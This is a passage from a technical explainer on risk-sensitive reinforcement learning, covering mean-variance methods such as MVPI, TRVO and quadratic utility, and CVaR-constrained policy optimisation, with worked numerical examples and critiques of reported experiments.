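m² ≥ 2ym − y²

The two sides are equal when y = m, so the squared mean is the maximum of 2ym − y² over all y. If m = 3, for instance, y = 2 gives 8, y = 3 gives 9 and y = 5 gives 5. This is a case of Fenchel duality, which describes a curved function as the highest of a family of straight lines. Substituting it into the objective gives

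m − λVar(X) = the maximum over y of { E[X − λX² + 2λyX] − λy² }

For a fixed y, the last term is constant, and the rest is the mean of an altered reward:

r̂ = r − λr² + 2λyr

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to the mean reward of the current policy.
2. Keep y fixed and improve the policy on r̂ with any standard method.

The first step makes the expression in braces equal to the true mean-variance objective of the current policy. The second step raises the expression or leaves it unchanged. The new policy's true objective is at least as high as the expression, so the true objective never falls from one round to the next.

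We can check this on the ten-step task from earlier. Policy P had rewards of 0 and 2, policy Q had rewards of 0.5 or 1.5, and both averaged 1 per step. With λ = 0.4 and y = 1, the altered reward is 1.8r − 0.4r², which averages 1.0 for P and 1.3 for Q. Subtracting λy² = 0.4 leaves 0.6 and 0.9, which equal the mean minus 0.4 times the per-step variances of 1 and 0.25.

The altered reward also equals r − λ(r − y)² plus a constant, so it penalises rewards above y as well as below it. It increases with r only up to y + 1/(2λ), which is 2.25 in this example. A reward of 3 therefore has an altered value of 1.8, less than the 2.0 for a reward of 2.

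If the robot in the hazard task averages a reward of 0.01 per step and earns 1 for reaching a goal, then with λ = 2 the altered reward for the goal is 1 − 2 + 0.04 = −0.96, and the robot would learn to avoid goals.

### Two algorithms for per-step variance

Zhang and colleagues call this alternation mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) and apply it to the discounted per-step variance. Its main advantage is that the second step can use any existing algorithm. If that algorithm is off-policy, the program only has to recompute r̂ from the stored rewards when y changes.

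They prove that the objective never falls and that, under standard smoothness conditions, the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may be only a local optimum. The proof assumes that each step finds the exact maximum. In their experiments, they set y to the average of recent rewards and update the policy once per iteration with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control.

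They tested this version, MVPI-TD3, on eight simulated robot tasks with λ = 1, adding a little random noise to every action. Each result averages ten training runs of a million steps. The table shows how the mean and variance of the episode return changed compared with ordinary TD3 on five of the tasks. TRVO is the trust-region method of Bisi and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues reimplemented with PPO.

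| Task | MVPI-TD3: mean | MVPI-TD3: variance | TRVO: mean | TRVO: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | −87% | −92% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | −85% | −97% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | −61% | 0% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | −25% | −57% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | −7% | +18% |

The Hopper and Swimmer results are impressive because the variance fell by more than half with almost no loss of return. On the three other tasks, the return fell by about half. Zhang and colleagues report that MVPI-TD3 beat TD3 on six of the eight tasks, but their score was the mean return minus the variance of the return. When returns are in the thousands, the variance can be so large that even a big loss of return barely changes this score.

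Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with TRVO mostly reflects the underlying algorithms, because TD3 did better than PPO on these tasks. Three older methods that penalise the variance of the episode's return learned almost nothing, except for one method on one task. This supports the argument that squares of single rewards are easier to learn from than squares of whole returns.

Bisi and colleagues had already developed nearly the same method, trust region volatility optimisation (TRVO), but derived it differently. TRVO also penalises the discounted per-step variance. They start from the reward r − λ(r − J)², where J is the current policy's average reward. This reward changes whenever the policy does, so the usual guarantees do not automatically apply. They show that holding J at its old value never overestimates the new policy's objective. The rewriting with y explains this,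 because the estimate is too low by λ times the squared difference between the new and old averages, which is never negative. TRVO is therefore MVPI with TRPO, a standard trust-region algorithm, in the second step.

The trust region guarantees that each new policy's objective is at least its predicted value minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the old and new policies. As with CPO, this guarantee holds for an ideal version of the algorithm, and the practical version relies on approximations.

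Bisi and colleagues tested TRVO mainly on trading the S&P 500 share index, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. In episodes of 50 days, the agent saw the last ten daily price changes and chose to buy, sell or stay out of the market, paying a fee for each change of position. They plot the results without listing the figures. At several levels of risk aversion, TRVO achieved better combinations of return and per-step variance than TRPO trained on an exponential utility of each reward. The TRPO version became unstable at high risk aversion. TRVO also beat a plain policy gradient for the same objective, but the plain version had not finished learning. Bisi and colleagues leave a test on new market data to future work, so the experiment gives little evidence about trading profits.

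### The whole return

For the episode variance, X is the whole return G, and the surrogate is G − λG² + 2λyG. An algorithm can't split this into per-step rewards, because G² contains products of rewards from different steps. It could give the whole amount as a reward at the end of the episode, but the best action would then depend on the reward collected so far, so the agent's state would have to include that total.

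Xie, Liu and colleagues, in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018), avoid paying out rewards step by step by using a policy gradient over complete episodes. They combine y and λ into one target, z = y + 1/(2λ). After each episode, the algorithm makes two updates:

z ← z + step × (2G + 1/λ − 2z)

θ ← θ + step × (2zG − G²) · ω

ω is the score of the episode, as before. The first update moves z towards the mean return plus 1/(2λ). Block coordinate ascent improves one group of variables at a time, here z and then θ.

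Apart from a constant factor, the second update is what the running-mean method of Tamar and colleagues would do with a plain variance penalty. The new part is mainly the analysis, which removes the need for very different step sizes and bounds the convergence rate. For a policy picked at random from those produced during training, the bound on the expected squared gradient shrinks as 1/√N after N episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it. Using the same episode for both updates leaves some bias, which shrinks with the step size.

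The experiments covered a portfolio with a safe asset and a locked-in risky one, an option the agent can exercise any time before expiry, and a buyer who decides when to accept a changing price. Xie and colleagues tuned λ separately for each algorithm. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return.

| Method | Portfolio | Option | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block coordinate ascent | 29.75 / 0.33 | 0.2478 / 0.0048 | −1.477 / 0.0046 |
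| Ordinary policy gradient | 29.17 / 1.18 | 0.2477 / 0.0092 | −1.477 / 0.0075 |
| Tamar and colleagues | 28.58 / 0.86 | 0.2240 / 0.0069 | −2.855 / 0.0042 |

Compared with the ordinary policy gradient, the new method cut the standard deviation by 72 per cent on the portfolio task and by 40 to 50 per cent on the other two. It also had a higher mean on the portfolio task. A risk-averse policy can't have a higher mean than the best risk-neutral policy, so the ordinary policy gradient had evidently not found it. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from better optimisation rather than the variance penalty.

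### When the starting point decides the result

An algorithm can get stuck even if its objective never falls. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, between a sure 0 and the earlier gamble that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability. With one step, the per-step and episode variances are the same. The gamble has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so with λ = 0.08 its objective is 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 2. The sure option's objective is 0, so the gamble is the better choice.

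The mean of the squared payoff is 200, so the gamble's surrogate score for a given y is

10 − 0.08 × 200 + 2 × 0.08 × y × 10 = −6 + 1.6y

The sure 0 always has a surrogate score of 0.

| | Sure 0 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | 0 | 2 |
| Surrogate score at y = 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Surrogate score at y = 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the algorithm starts at y = 0, it chooses the sure 0, whose mean is 0, so y stays at 0. If it starts at y = 10, it chooses the gamble, whose mean is 10, so y stays at 10. Both outcomes are fixed points, and the algorithm switches between them at y = 3.75. An agent that begins with a cautious policy may therefore never discover that a riskier one is better.

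The opposite error is also possible. At y = 10, both payoffs of the gamble are equally far from y, and the surrogate score is 10 for every λ. An algorithm that starts with the gamble will keep it even at λ = 0.2, where the gamble's true objective is −10.

Smaller policy updates do not solve the problem. If the agent takes the gamble with probability p, the true objective at λ = 0.08 is −6p + 8p². This is 0 at p = 0, falls to about −1.1 at p = 0.375 and rises to 2 at p = 1. If the agent starts at the sure 0, any small step towards the gamble lowers the objective. The objective dips because mixing two policies with different means adds variance of its own.

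Since y is a single number, the designer can try several starting values and compare the true objectives of the resulting policies. A more thorough search trains a policy for each value of y, keeping y fixed, and picks the policy with the best true objective. If the values are 2 apart and cover the range of possible means, one of them lies within 1 of the best policy's mean. The chosen policy's objective is then at most λ × 1² = 0.08 worse than the best policy's, provided that each training run finds its optimum. However, trying ten values of y requires ten training runs, and a neural network may not find the optimum in any of them.

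### A fixed target

Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization*, stop updating the target altogether. Their method also concerns the episode variance. The designer picks a target return ζ, and the agent minimises

E[(ζ − G)²] = (ζ − E[G])² + Var(G)

This is equivalent to maximising a quadratic utility, αG − ½βG², with ζ = α/β. The formula has no squared mean to estimate separately, so one episode gives an unbiased gradient. It also has no y that can get stuck at a poor value.

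If the optimal policy's mean return is at most the target ζ, no other policy has a higher mean with the same variance, or a lower variance with the same mean. If ζ is too low, the agent will give up reward to get closer to it. Kato and colleagues recommend checking that the average return stays below ζ.

The drawback is that the designer no longer chooses λ directly. Comparing ζ with the target z of Xie and colleagues shows that, for a policy with mean return m, the effective weight is

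λ = 1 / (2(ζ − m))

In a simulated portfolio task, a target of 10 produced a mean of 6.39 and a variance of 31.2, so the effective λ was about 0.14. A target of 4 produced a mean of 2.19 and a variance of 18.5, so the effective λ was about 0.28. An ordinary policy gradient produced a mean of 6.73 and a variance of 32.6.

Kato and colleagues conclude that their method finds better trade-offs than its rivals in almost all cases. But they tabulate results for Xie and colleagues' method at only two penalty weights, 10 and 100, which are at least 35 times the effective weights above. That method's mean return of only about 0.3 is unsurprising with such a heavy penalty.

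Kato and colleagues also tested the methods on monthly data for US shares from 2000 to 2020, grouped into 25, 48 or 100 portfolios. They measured performance as the yearly mean return divided by its standard deviation. The best of three targets scored 1.12, 1.01 and 1.05 on the three datasets, compared with 0.87, 0.76 and 0.70 for the best of three weights in the method of Xie and colleagues. However, the target of 1.5, which was best on the first dataset, scored only 0.57 on the second, slightly below the 0.59 from dividing the money equally. An investor choosing a target in advance could easily have done worse than the best figures suggest.

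### What λ means and how it scales

The weight λ is how much mean reward the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance. With λ = 0, the agent ignores variance, and with λ = 0.08, it accepts up to 12.5 more units of variance for one extra unit of mean reward.

As the gamble showed earlier, λ has to change with the unit of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, dividing λ by 10 keeps the balance the same:

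10m − (λ/10) × 100 Var(X) = 10 × (m − λVar(X))

The gamble then pays 0 or 200. With λ = 0.008, its objective is 100 − 80 = 20, ten times the earlier 2, and the agent still prefers it to the sure 0. If λ stays at 0.08, the objective is 100 − 800 = −700. The starting value of y also has to be 10 times larger.

The same λ can also mean different things for the two variances. Over an episode of T undiscounted steps, the per-step objective multiplied by T is

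E[G] − λ × T × per-step variance

If the rewards at different steps are uncorrelated and have the same mean, the episode variance is T times the per-step variance, and the two objectives agree. If each episode is all good or all bad, as under policy Q, the episode variance is T² times the per-step variance, so the episode penalty is T times the total per-step penalty. With ten steps and λ = 0.1, the per-step version deducts 0.25 from Q's mean return of 10, and the episode version deducts 2.5.

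### A penalty at every decision

Another way to build the variance into ordinary learning is to subtract a penalty each time the critic looks ahead to the next state. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, do this for Q(s, a), the critic's estimate of the future reward after action a in state s. In the simplest version, the critic learns towards

r + γ · max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) − β · V̂(s′, a′)]

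where β is the penalty weight and V̂ stands for the variance of the future return. This look-ahead is called a backup. Each Q already contains the penalties for later steps, so the penalties add up along the episode.

The sum of the penalties at each decision can be very different from one penalty on the whole return, even if V̂ is the exact variance. Suppose two routes lead to the same gamble, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, and there is no discounting. The short route takes two decisions. The long one takes ten but collects 3 more reward on the way. With β = 0.01, a penalty on the whole return subtracts 1 from either route, so the long route is better, 12 to 9. A penalty at every decision counts the gamble's variance twice on the short route and ten times on the long one, so the short route is better, 8 to 3.

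A penalty at every decision also does not account for how risks offset each other. In the earlier two-room example, the gamble in room Y gave a higher mean and a lower variance overall than the sure 0. But within room Y the gamble has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, so with β = 0.5 its score is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, and the robot takes the sure 0.

In return, the learning problem is simpler. If V̂ is fixed and bounded, the backup has exactly one solution, and Q-learning converges to it from any starting point. The proof by Panda and colleagues assumes that V̂ is fixed, but the algorithm keeps changing V̂ during training, so the solution it reaches can depend on how V̂ changed.

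Panda and colleagues also use substitutes for the variance of the return. One version, random scaling, measures how much the critic's estimates have moved around their running average during training. The other, the bootstrap, keeps ten copies of the critic, updates each on a random half of the steps and measures how much their estimates differ. Neither requires a separately trained variance critic. But differences between the copies mainly reflect a lack of data, and they can shrink as learning settles even if the returns remain just as random. The two signals also have different scales, so the same β does not imply the same caution.

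In a grid world with a noisy region in the middle, random scaling with β = 0.1 reduced the variance of the return from about 3,000 to 500, with little change in its mean. A second test used a simulator of superconducting wire production. Panda and colleagues fitted the simulator to 58,240 factory measurements, then added their own noise model. The agent adjusted a heater to keep the wire's critical current (the most current it can carry without loss) high and steady. The table shows the results for random scaling over ten training runs.

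| β | Mean critical current (amperes) | Standard deviation of return | Mean of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

A moderate penalty reduced the standard deviation by 63 per cent and lowered the current by about 5 or 6 per cent. Raising β to 1 made the returns more variable again, which could not happen if the agent were exactly maximising the mean minus β times the true variance. Panda and colleagues describe this penalty as too strong and harmful to both goals. Yet the worst tenth of returns at this setting had the highest average in the table, so a designer concerned with bad episodes might well prefer it.

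## Enforcing a CVaR limit

Reducing the variance does not necessarily improve the worst episodes. In the wire-production test, the smallest penalty cut the standard deviation of the return by a quarter but left the average of the worst tenth of returns unchanged. A CVaR limit constrains that average directly. The standard method to enforce this limit combines the multiplier with the threshold formula for CVaR.

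### The threshold formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the CVaR as the lowest value of ν + (1/α) · E[max(C − ν, 0)] over all thresholds ν. The table lists values of this expression at α = 0.1 for policy B, which costs 7 in 99 per cent of episodes and 307 in the other 1 per cent.

| Threshold ν | Mean excess over ν | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 7 | 3 | 37 |
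| 25 | 2.82 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 2.07 | 120.7 |

The minimum is 37, at ν = 7, which agrees with the direct calculation. Every other threshold gives a higher value. If an algorithm finds any threshold at which the expression is within the budget d, the policy therefore meets the CVaR limit, even if that threshold isn't the VaR. Chow and colleagues use this to search for the policy and the threshold together. For an agent that maximises its return, the Lagrangian is

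L = E[G] − λ(ν + (1/α) · E[max(C − ν, 0)] − d)

### Three updates

After each batch of episodes, their algorithm makes three updates. With ω for the score of an episode, as before, they are

ν ← ν + step × λ × (share of episodes with C ≥ ν, divided by α, minus 1)

θ ← θ + step × average of [G − (λ/α) · max(C − ν, 0)] · ω

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (ν + average excess/α − d))

Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.1, ν is 30 and λ is 0.1. Of 20 episodes, 17 cost less than 30 and the others cost 40, 50 and 90.

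1. The share of episodes above the threshold is 15 per cent, which is more than α, so ν rises.
2. The penalty per hazard step above ν is λ/α = 1. The policy update subtracts 10, 20 and 60 from the returns of the three costly episodes and nothing from the others.
3. The average excess is 90/20 = 4.5, so the expression equals 30 + 45 = 75. This is 50 over budget, and λ rises.

The CVaR of this batch is 70, the average of 50 and 90. The expression falls to 70 when ν is between 40 and 50.

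The step sizes differ, as in the variance method with two critics. The threshold moves fastest, followed by the policy and then the multiplier. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. A VaR limit is simpler because the designer fixes the cost ceiling in advance. The policy update subtracts λ from the return of every episode whose cost reaches that ceiling.

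The methods were tested on a problem in which a buyer must accept a changing price within 20 steps and pays a small fee for waiting. The CVaR limit was 3 at α = 0.05, and the policy gradient versions used 500,000 sample episodes.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.113 | 3.331 |
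| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, VaR limit | 1.817 | 4.006 |

Both CVaR methods met the limit, but the policy gradient version was much too cautious. Its cost was almost always 2, well below the limit, but its mean cost was 70 per cent higher than without a limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum. The VaR method had a VaR of 2.3, also well below the limit, but its worst 5 per cent of outcomes averaged 4.0.

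### Why the policy needs the running cost

Suppose ν is 20 and the robot, near the end of an episode, can take a shortcut with 15 hazard steps. If it has had no hazard steps so far, the total will be 15 and the shortcut adds no penalty. If it has already had 20, all 15 steps add to the penalty. The best action may therefore depend on how many hazard steps the robot has already had, even when its position and the time left are the same. This problem doesn't arise under an expected-cost limit, because every hazard step counts equally whatever came before.

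The solution is to add one number to the state, the remaining allowance z. It starts at ν and falls by the cost of each step, and with discounting the algorithm also divides it by γ each time. If z is negative at the end of the episode, the penalty is λ/α times the shortfall. Chow and colleagues credit Ott and Bäuerle with the proof that an optimal policy needs no memory beyond this running total and the time. For fixed ν and λ, the problem on the enlarged state is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

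Some methods avoid the extra number by applying CVaR at every step to the value of the next state. This nested CVaR can be far stricter than the CVaR of the episode. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10 per cent chance of a cost of 1. At α = 0.1, the nested CVaR is 10 because it counts the worst case at every step, while the CVaR of the total cost is about 2.85.

Another approach decomposes the CVaR and tracks a tail share instead of a running cost. The CVaR is the highest expected cost over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it really is. The decomposition makes bad next states more likely, gives each state its own tail share, and picks the best action for every combination of state and share. A separate 2015 paper by Chow, Tamar and colleagues built an algorithm on it. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in 2023 that the decomposition optimises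 the wrong objective and misses the true optimal policy, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026).

A small example shows how it can go wrong. A coin toss sends the robot to room X or room Y. In Y the cost is always 5. In X the robot can take a sure cost of 10 or a gamble that costs 0 or 15 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 10 with either choice. With the sure cost, the worst half of episodes are the ones in X, which all cost 10. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the episodes that cost 15 and an equal number that cost 5, for an average of 10.

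The decomposition gives 8.75 because it lets the action depend on the altered probabilities. If they make room X certain, the robot gambles, for an expected cost of 7.5. If they leave X at one half but make the gamble always cost 15, the robot takes the action that always costs 10, and the average over both rooms is again 7.5. The worst case gives X a probability of 0.75, at an expected cost of 8.75. A robot has to commit to a policy without knowing which case applies, so it can't achieve 8.75.

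### Charging the penalty as it arises

The running-cost method is correct, but its penalty comes only at the end of the episode, so the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it. Muni and colleagues spread the penalty over the episode. In terms of costs, the charge at each step is the increase in the excess over the threshold:

charge = max(new running cost − ν, 0) − max(old running cost − ν, 0)

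With ν = 20 and 25 hazard steps, the first 20 have no charge and each of the last five has a charge of 1. The charges add up to 5, the same excess as before, so the best policy doesn't change. With discounting, the charges are computed the same way from the rescaled allowance z.

The change also fixes a problem with processes that never end. If the penalty comes only at the end, a critic that is zero in every state satisfies the recursion. Value iteration, which applies the recursion repeatedly, then converges to zero from any bounded starting guess, as if there were no risk. When the penalty is applied step by step, value iteration converges to the correct values from any such guess.

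Since z can take any value, the algorithm rounds it to a grid. Muni and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of CVaR is at most γ/((1 − γ)α) times the grid spacing. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, that is 990 times the spacing, so the bound is small only if the grid is very fine. But a single training run covers every value of α. The new allowance can be computed from the old one and the observed reward, so one observed step can update the estimates for all allowances.

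They tested the method on a grid where each move costs 1, a crater costs 10 and the robot sometimes slips in the wrong direction. They used 5,000 allowance levels and ten training runs. The robot took a longer, safer route as α fell, and for small α its CVaR was better than that of a risk-neutral policy. The Q-learning version closely matched the exact calculation except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. The tests did not use neural networks and maximised the CVaR of the return instead of limiting the CVaR of a cost. To enforce a cost limit, an algorithm could subtract λ/α times each charge from the reward. The charge would still be zero until the running cost reaches ν, so the robot would receive no immediate penalty for its first hazard steps.

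### Few episodes in the tail

In a batch of N episodes, only about αN fall in the worst fraction α. The relative variance of the CVaR estimate therefore shrinks roughly as 1/(αN), and its relative error as 1/√(αN). To match the accuracy of a mean estimated from 100 episodes, a CVaR estimate may need about 1,000 episodes at α = 0.1 and 10,000 at α = 0.01.

For policy B, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is 7 in the 37 per cent of 100-episode batches without a disaster. It is 37, the true value, in batches with one disaster and 67 in batches with two. If the budget is 25, the multiplier falls after every batch without a disaster, as it did under the variance cap.

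The gradient can also vanish when the worst episodes are all alike. Suppose a robot has a cost of 40 in 80 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. At α = 0.1, the VaR is 40 and no episode exceeds it, so the CVaR term gives every episode a weight of zero. More data would not help, because the CVaR stays at 40 until the share of costly episodes falls below 10 per cent. With a budget of 25, the multiplier keeps rising, but it multiplies a gradient of zero. Holding ν at the budget would give each costly episode a positive weight, because its cost would exceed ν by 15.

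*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) reports vanishing gradients in a maze where each step has a reward of −1. Many early episodes end badly in the same way, so an agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient learns nothing from the few that reach the goal. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success". The problem is milder with a CVaR limit than with a CVaR objective, because the reward part of the gradient still uses every episode.

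### Getting more from each batch

One remedy is to make bad episodes more common in training. Luo and Delage describe how Greenberg and colleagues steer the sampling towards high-risk conditions. For B, suppose the designer could raise the share of disasters from 1 to 10 per cent and give each one a tenth of its normal weight to compensate. The chance that a 100-episode batch contains no disasters would then drop from 37 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. This requires a simulator that lets the designer control the source of the danger, such as the floor layout.

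Other methods use the good episodes too. *Return Capping*, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues, maximises the average return after capping every return at the VaR of the best policy. Every episode below the cap counts, even if it isn't among the worst, but the designer rarely knows the right cap in advance. A 2024 method by Kim and Min learns to predict whether an episode will end in the tail and weights each reward by that probability.

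Luo and Delage instead exploit the fact that the CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. They maximise

(1 − w) · CVaR + w · average VaR over levels from 0 to α

where w is between 0 and 1. Both parts equal the same quantity, so the objective is unchanged, but their gradients use different data. Unlike CVaR, VaR has a valid step-by-step recursion, so a critic can learn it from every step of every episode.

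Each episode starts at a random level between 0 and α, which the algorithm adjusts after every reward. Suppose the level starts at 0.1, the critic estimates the 10 per cent quantile of the return at −30, and the first reward is −1. Without discounting, the return from the next state must be −29 to match that quantile. If −29 is the 6 per cent quantile there, the level becomes 0.06. The VaR part of the gradient then favours actions that turn out better than the quantile at the current level. Luo and Delage have no proof that this part converges from an arbitrary start, but the designer can reduce w to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient.

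They compared the methods on three tasks with 20 episodes per update and ten training runs each.

- In the maze, one square on the shortest route has a noisy reward with a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, only two episodes per batch are in the tail, and the plain CVaR gradient failed to learn. Return capping had high returns but did not find the safe route in every run, even with the correct VaR supplied. The new method quickly settled on the safe route.
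- In LunarLander, landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 100. At α = 0.2, only the new method landed on the left almost every time.
- In a pole-balancing task, positions to the right of the centre add noise at every step. The plain CVaR gradient avoided them but learned slowly, while return capping learned fast but did not avoid them consistently. The new method did both.

Luo and Delage chose these tasks because the cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. The noise is frequent wherever it occurs, so the results give little evidence about disasters as rare as B's.

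### Critics that predict the whole distribution

A distributional critic usually predicts evenly spaced quantiles of the future cost. Averaging the highest fraction α of them gives an estimate of the CVaR. Luo and Delage's critic outputs the lowest quantile and a series of non-negative increments, so the quantiles are always in order.

The number of quantiles limits how rare a disaster the critic can represent. With 20 quantiles, the highest is at the 97.5 per cent level, so even a perfectly trained critic would predict a cost of 7 for B at every level and give an estimated CVaR of 7. With 100 quantiles, the highest is at the 99.5 per cent level and equals 307, and the average of the top ten is the correct CVaR of 37. A critic that needs less computation learns only the mean and variance and assumes a normal distribution.

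An agent with a distributional critic still needs the running cost. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that common methods that derive a risk-averse policy from the critic's predicted distribution optimise neither the episode CVaR nor the nested CVaR.

### Limits on several tail levels

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. It suits a designer who worries about both fairly common overruns and rare disasters. For instance, policy A satisfies a limit of 120 on the earlier average of the CVaRs at α = 0.1 and α = 0.01, but policy B violates it.

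To enforce such a limit, the algorithm keeps one threshold for each level. With equal weights on these two levels, the expression to limit is

½(ν₁ + E[max(C − ν₁, 0)]/0.1) + ½(ν₂ + E[max(C − ν₂, 0)]/0.01)

If the thresholds are 20 and 100, the first 20 hazard steps carry no penalty. Each step from 21 to 100 has a weight of 5, and each step above 100 has a weight of 55. With more levels, the designer can approximate any penalty that gets steadily steeper. The sampling problem remains, since the part for α = 0.01 depends on the worst 1 per cent of episodes.

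### Why the multiplier can miss the best mixture

For expected-cost limits, the duality gap is zero because the cost of a mixture of policies is the average of their costs. CVaR, like variance, does not average this way. Suppose policy S always has a return and cost of 0, and policy T always has a return of 10 and a cost of 40. The limit on the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20, and the robot can choose between S and T at random at the start of each episode.

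| Share of episodes with T | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The best mixture within the limit uses T in 5 per cent of episodes and has a mean return of 0.5, but the multiplier method never finds it. For a given λ, the Lagrangian is 20λ for S and 10 − 20λ for T, and any mixture has a lower value than the better of the two. The method therefore picks T when λ is below 0.25 and S when it is above. At λ = 0.25, S and T both have a value of 5, which is the dual value, so the duality gap is 4.5.

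The dual value is the return the robot could get if the CVaR of a mixture were the average of its policies' CVaRs, because the robot could then use T in half its episodes. That mixture actually has a CVaR of 40. Saving policies from many rounds and drawing one at random works for expected-cost limits, but it can therefore produce twice the permitted CVaR. Mixing policies can also raise the variance. If a share p of episodes uses T, the variance of the cost is 1,600p(1 − p), which is zero for each policy alone but 400 for an equal mixture.

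Chow and colleagues suggest making their overcautious buyer less cautious by mixing its policy with the risk-neutral one until the CVaR equals the limit. They argue that this works because CVaR is convex. CVaR is convex when costs are added together, but choosing at random between two policies gives a CVaR at least as high as the weighted average of their CVaRs. A suitable mixture still exists, but it may contain much less of the risk-neutral policy than the two CVaRs imply.

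### Fixing the threshold

The gap disappears if ν stays fixed while the multiplier adjusts. The CVaR limit then becomes a limit on the mean excess:

E[max(C − ν, 0)] ≤ α(d − ν)

The mean excess of a mixture is the average of the mean excesses, so this is an ordinary expected-cost constraint once the state includes the running cost. For S and T with ν = 0, the limit is 40p ≤ 2, which allows T in 5 per cent of episodes. The dual value now equals the best return, 0.5. With ν = 10, the limit is 30p ≤ 1 and the best return is only 0.33. With ν = 20, the robot can't use T at all.

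The gap arises because Chow and colleagues let ν adjust fastest, inside the search for the multiplier. To avoid it, the algorithm has to compare thresholds ν in an outer search and find the right multiplier for each. Since ν is a single number, the designer can try a grid of values, though each one requires a separate constrained training run.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

Lee and colleagues develop the outer search for single-step CVaR and for a wider family of measures, the optimized certainty equivalents. For a random reward Z, these have the form

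the maximum over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] }

The function g is a utility that weighs shortfalls below t more heavily than gains above it. If g subtracts 1/α for each unit of shortfall and adds nothing for gains, the expression equals the average of the worst fraction α of rewards. An exponential g gives exponential utility. With g(u) = u − λu², the expression equals the mean minus λ times the variance, and t corresponds to y in the mean-variance surrogate. This g decreases once u is large enough, so it belongs to the family only if it is held constant after its peak. That change gives the monotone version of Maccheroni and colleagues.

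For a fixed t, the altered reward is an ordinary reward, so the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies if some policy is strictly within the limits. For the whole problem, Lee and colleagues also require that such a policy exist for every threshold in some range around the best one. If it does, an outer search over that range adds no error, and a neural network that can match any policy to within ε adds an error of order ε/(1 − γ). The condition holds for S and T because S is strictly within the limit for every threshold from 0 to just under 20.

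They leave open whether full duality holds without such conditions. S and T show that it doesn't if the threshold is part of the inner search, because episode CVaR and single-step CVaR are the same in a single-step task.

In each round, the algorithm trains the policy on the altered reward with any standard method, then updates λ and t by one small step each. The bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁸ for an error of ε, and each round needs a nearly optimal policy. The theory also requires t to change much more slowly than λ, but the experiments used the same step size of 0.00005 for both.

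The table compares the method with unconstrained PPO on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All four use Point, the simplest robot in the suite, and the results are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | With CVaR limit: reward | With CVaR limit: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.29 | 150.76 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Circle | 60.18 | 206.74 | 39.19 | 0 |
| Goal | 21.89 | 45.09 | 13.56 | 0 |
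| Push | 0.93 | 38.48 | 2.42 | 0 |

The costs are impressively low, although the robot gave up 89 per cent of its reward on the Button task. However, the experiment hardly tests CVaR. The limit was zero and each step's cost was 0 or 1, so an expected-cost limit of zero would have required the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues also returned the robot to the same starting state after every episode, which removes much of the variation that a CVaR limit should control.

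The tests on four simulated walking and swimming robots are more informative because speed varies continuously. Lee and colleagues limited the CVaR of the speed and added noise to every action. After up to 18 million training steps, λ and t had settled, and t matched the intended quantile of the speeds in 100 new episodes. This indicates that the algorithm finds the right threshold for single-step risk. The experiments did not test a limit on the CVaR of a whole episode.

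## Using the mean and variance to bound the tail

A CVaR estimate uses only the worst few episodes in a batch, while the mean and the standard deviation use all of them. Several methods therefore limit a combination of the mean and the standard deviation σ of the episode cost:

E[C] + kσ ≤ d

If k is large enough, this also keeps the tail within the budget. How large k must be depends on what the designer assumes about the distribution of costs.

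### The value of k that always works

Let T be the CVaR at level α, so the worst share α of episodes has an average cost of T. This is T − E[C] above the overall mean. To balance it, the other episodes must on average be α/(1 − α) times as far below the mean. Even if all costs within each group were equal, the variance would be

α(T − E[C])² + (1 − α) · (α/(1 − α))² · (T − E[C])² = (α/(1 − α)) · (T − E[C])²

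Differences within the groups can only increase the variance. Rearranging gives
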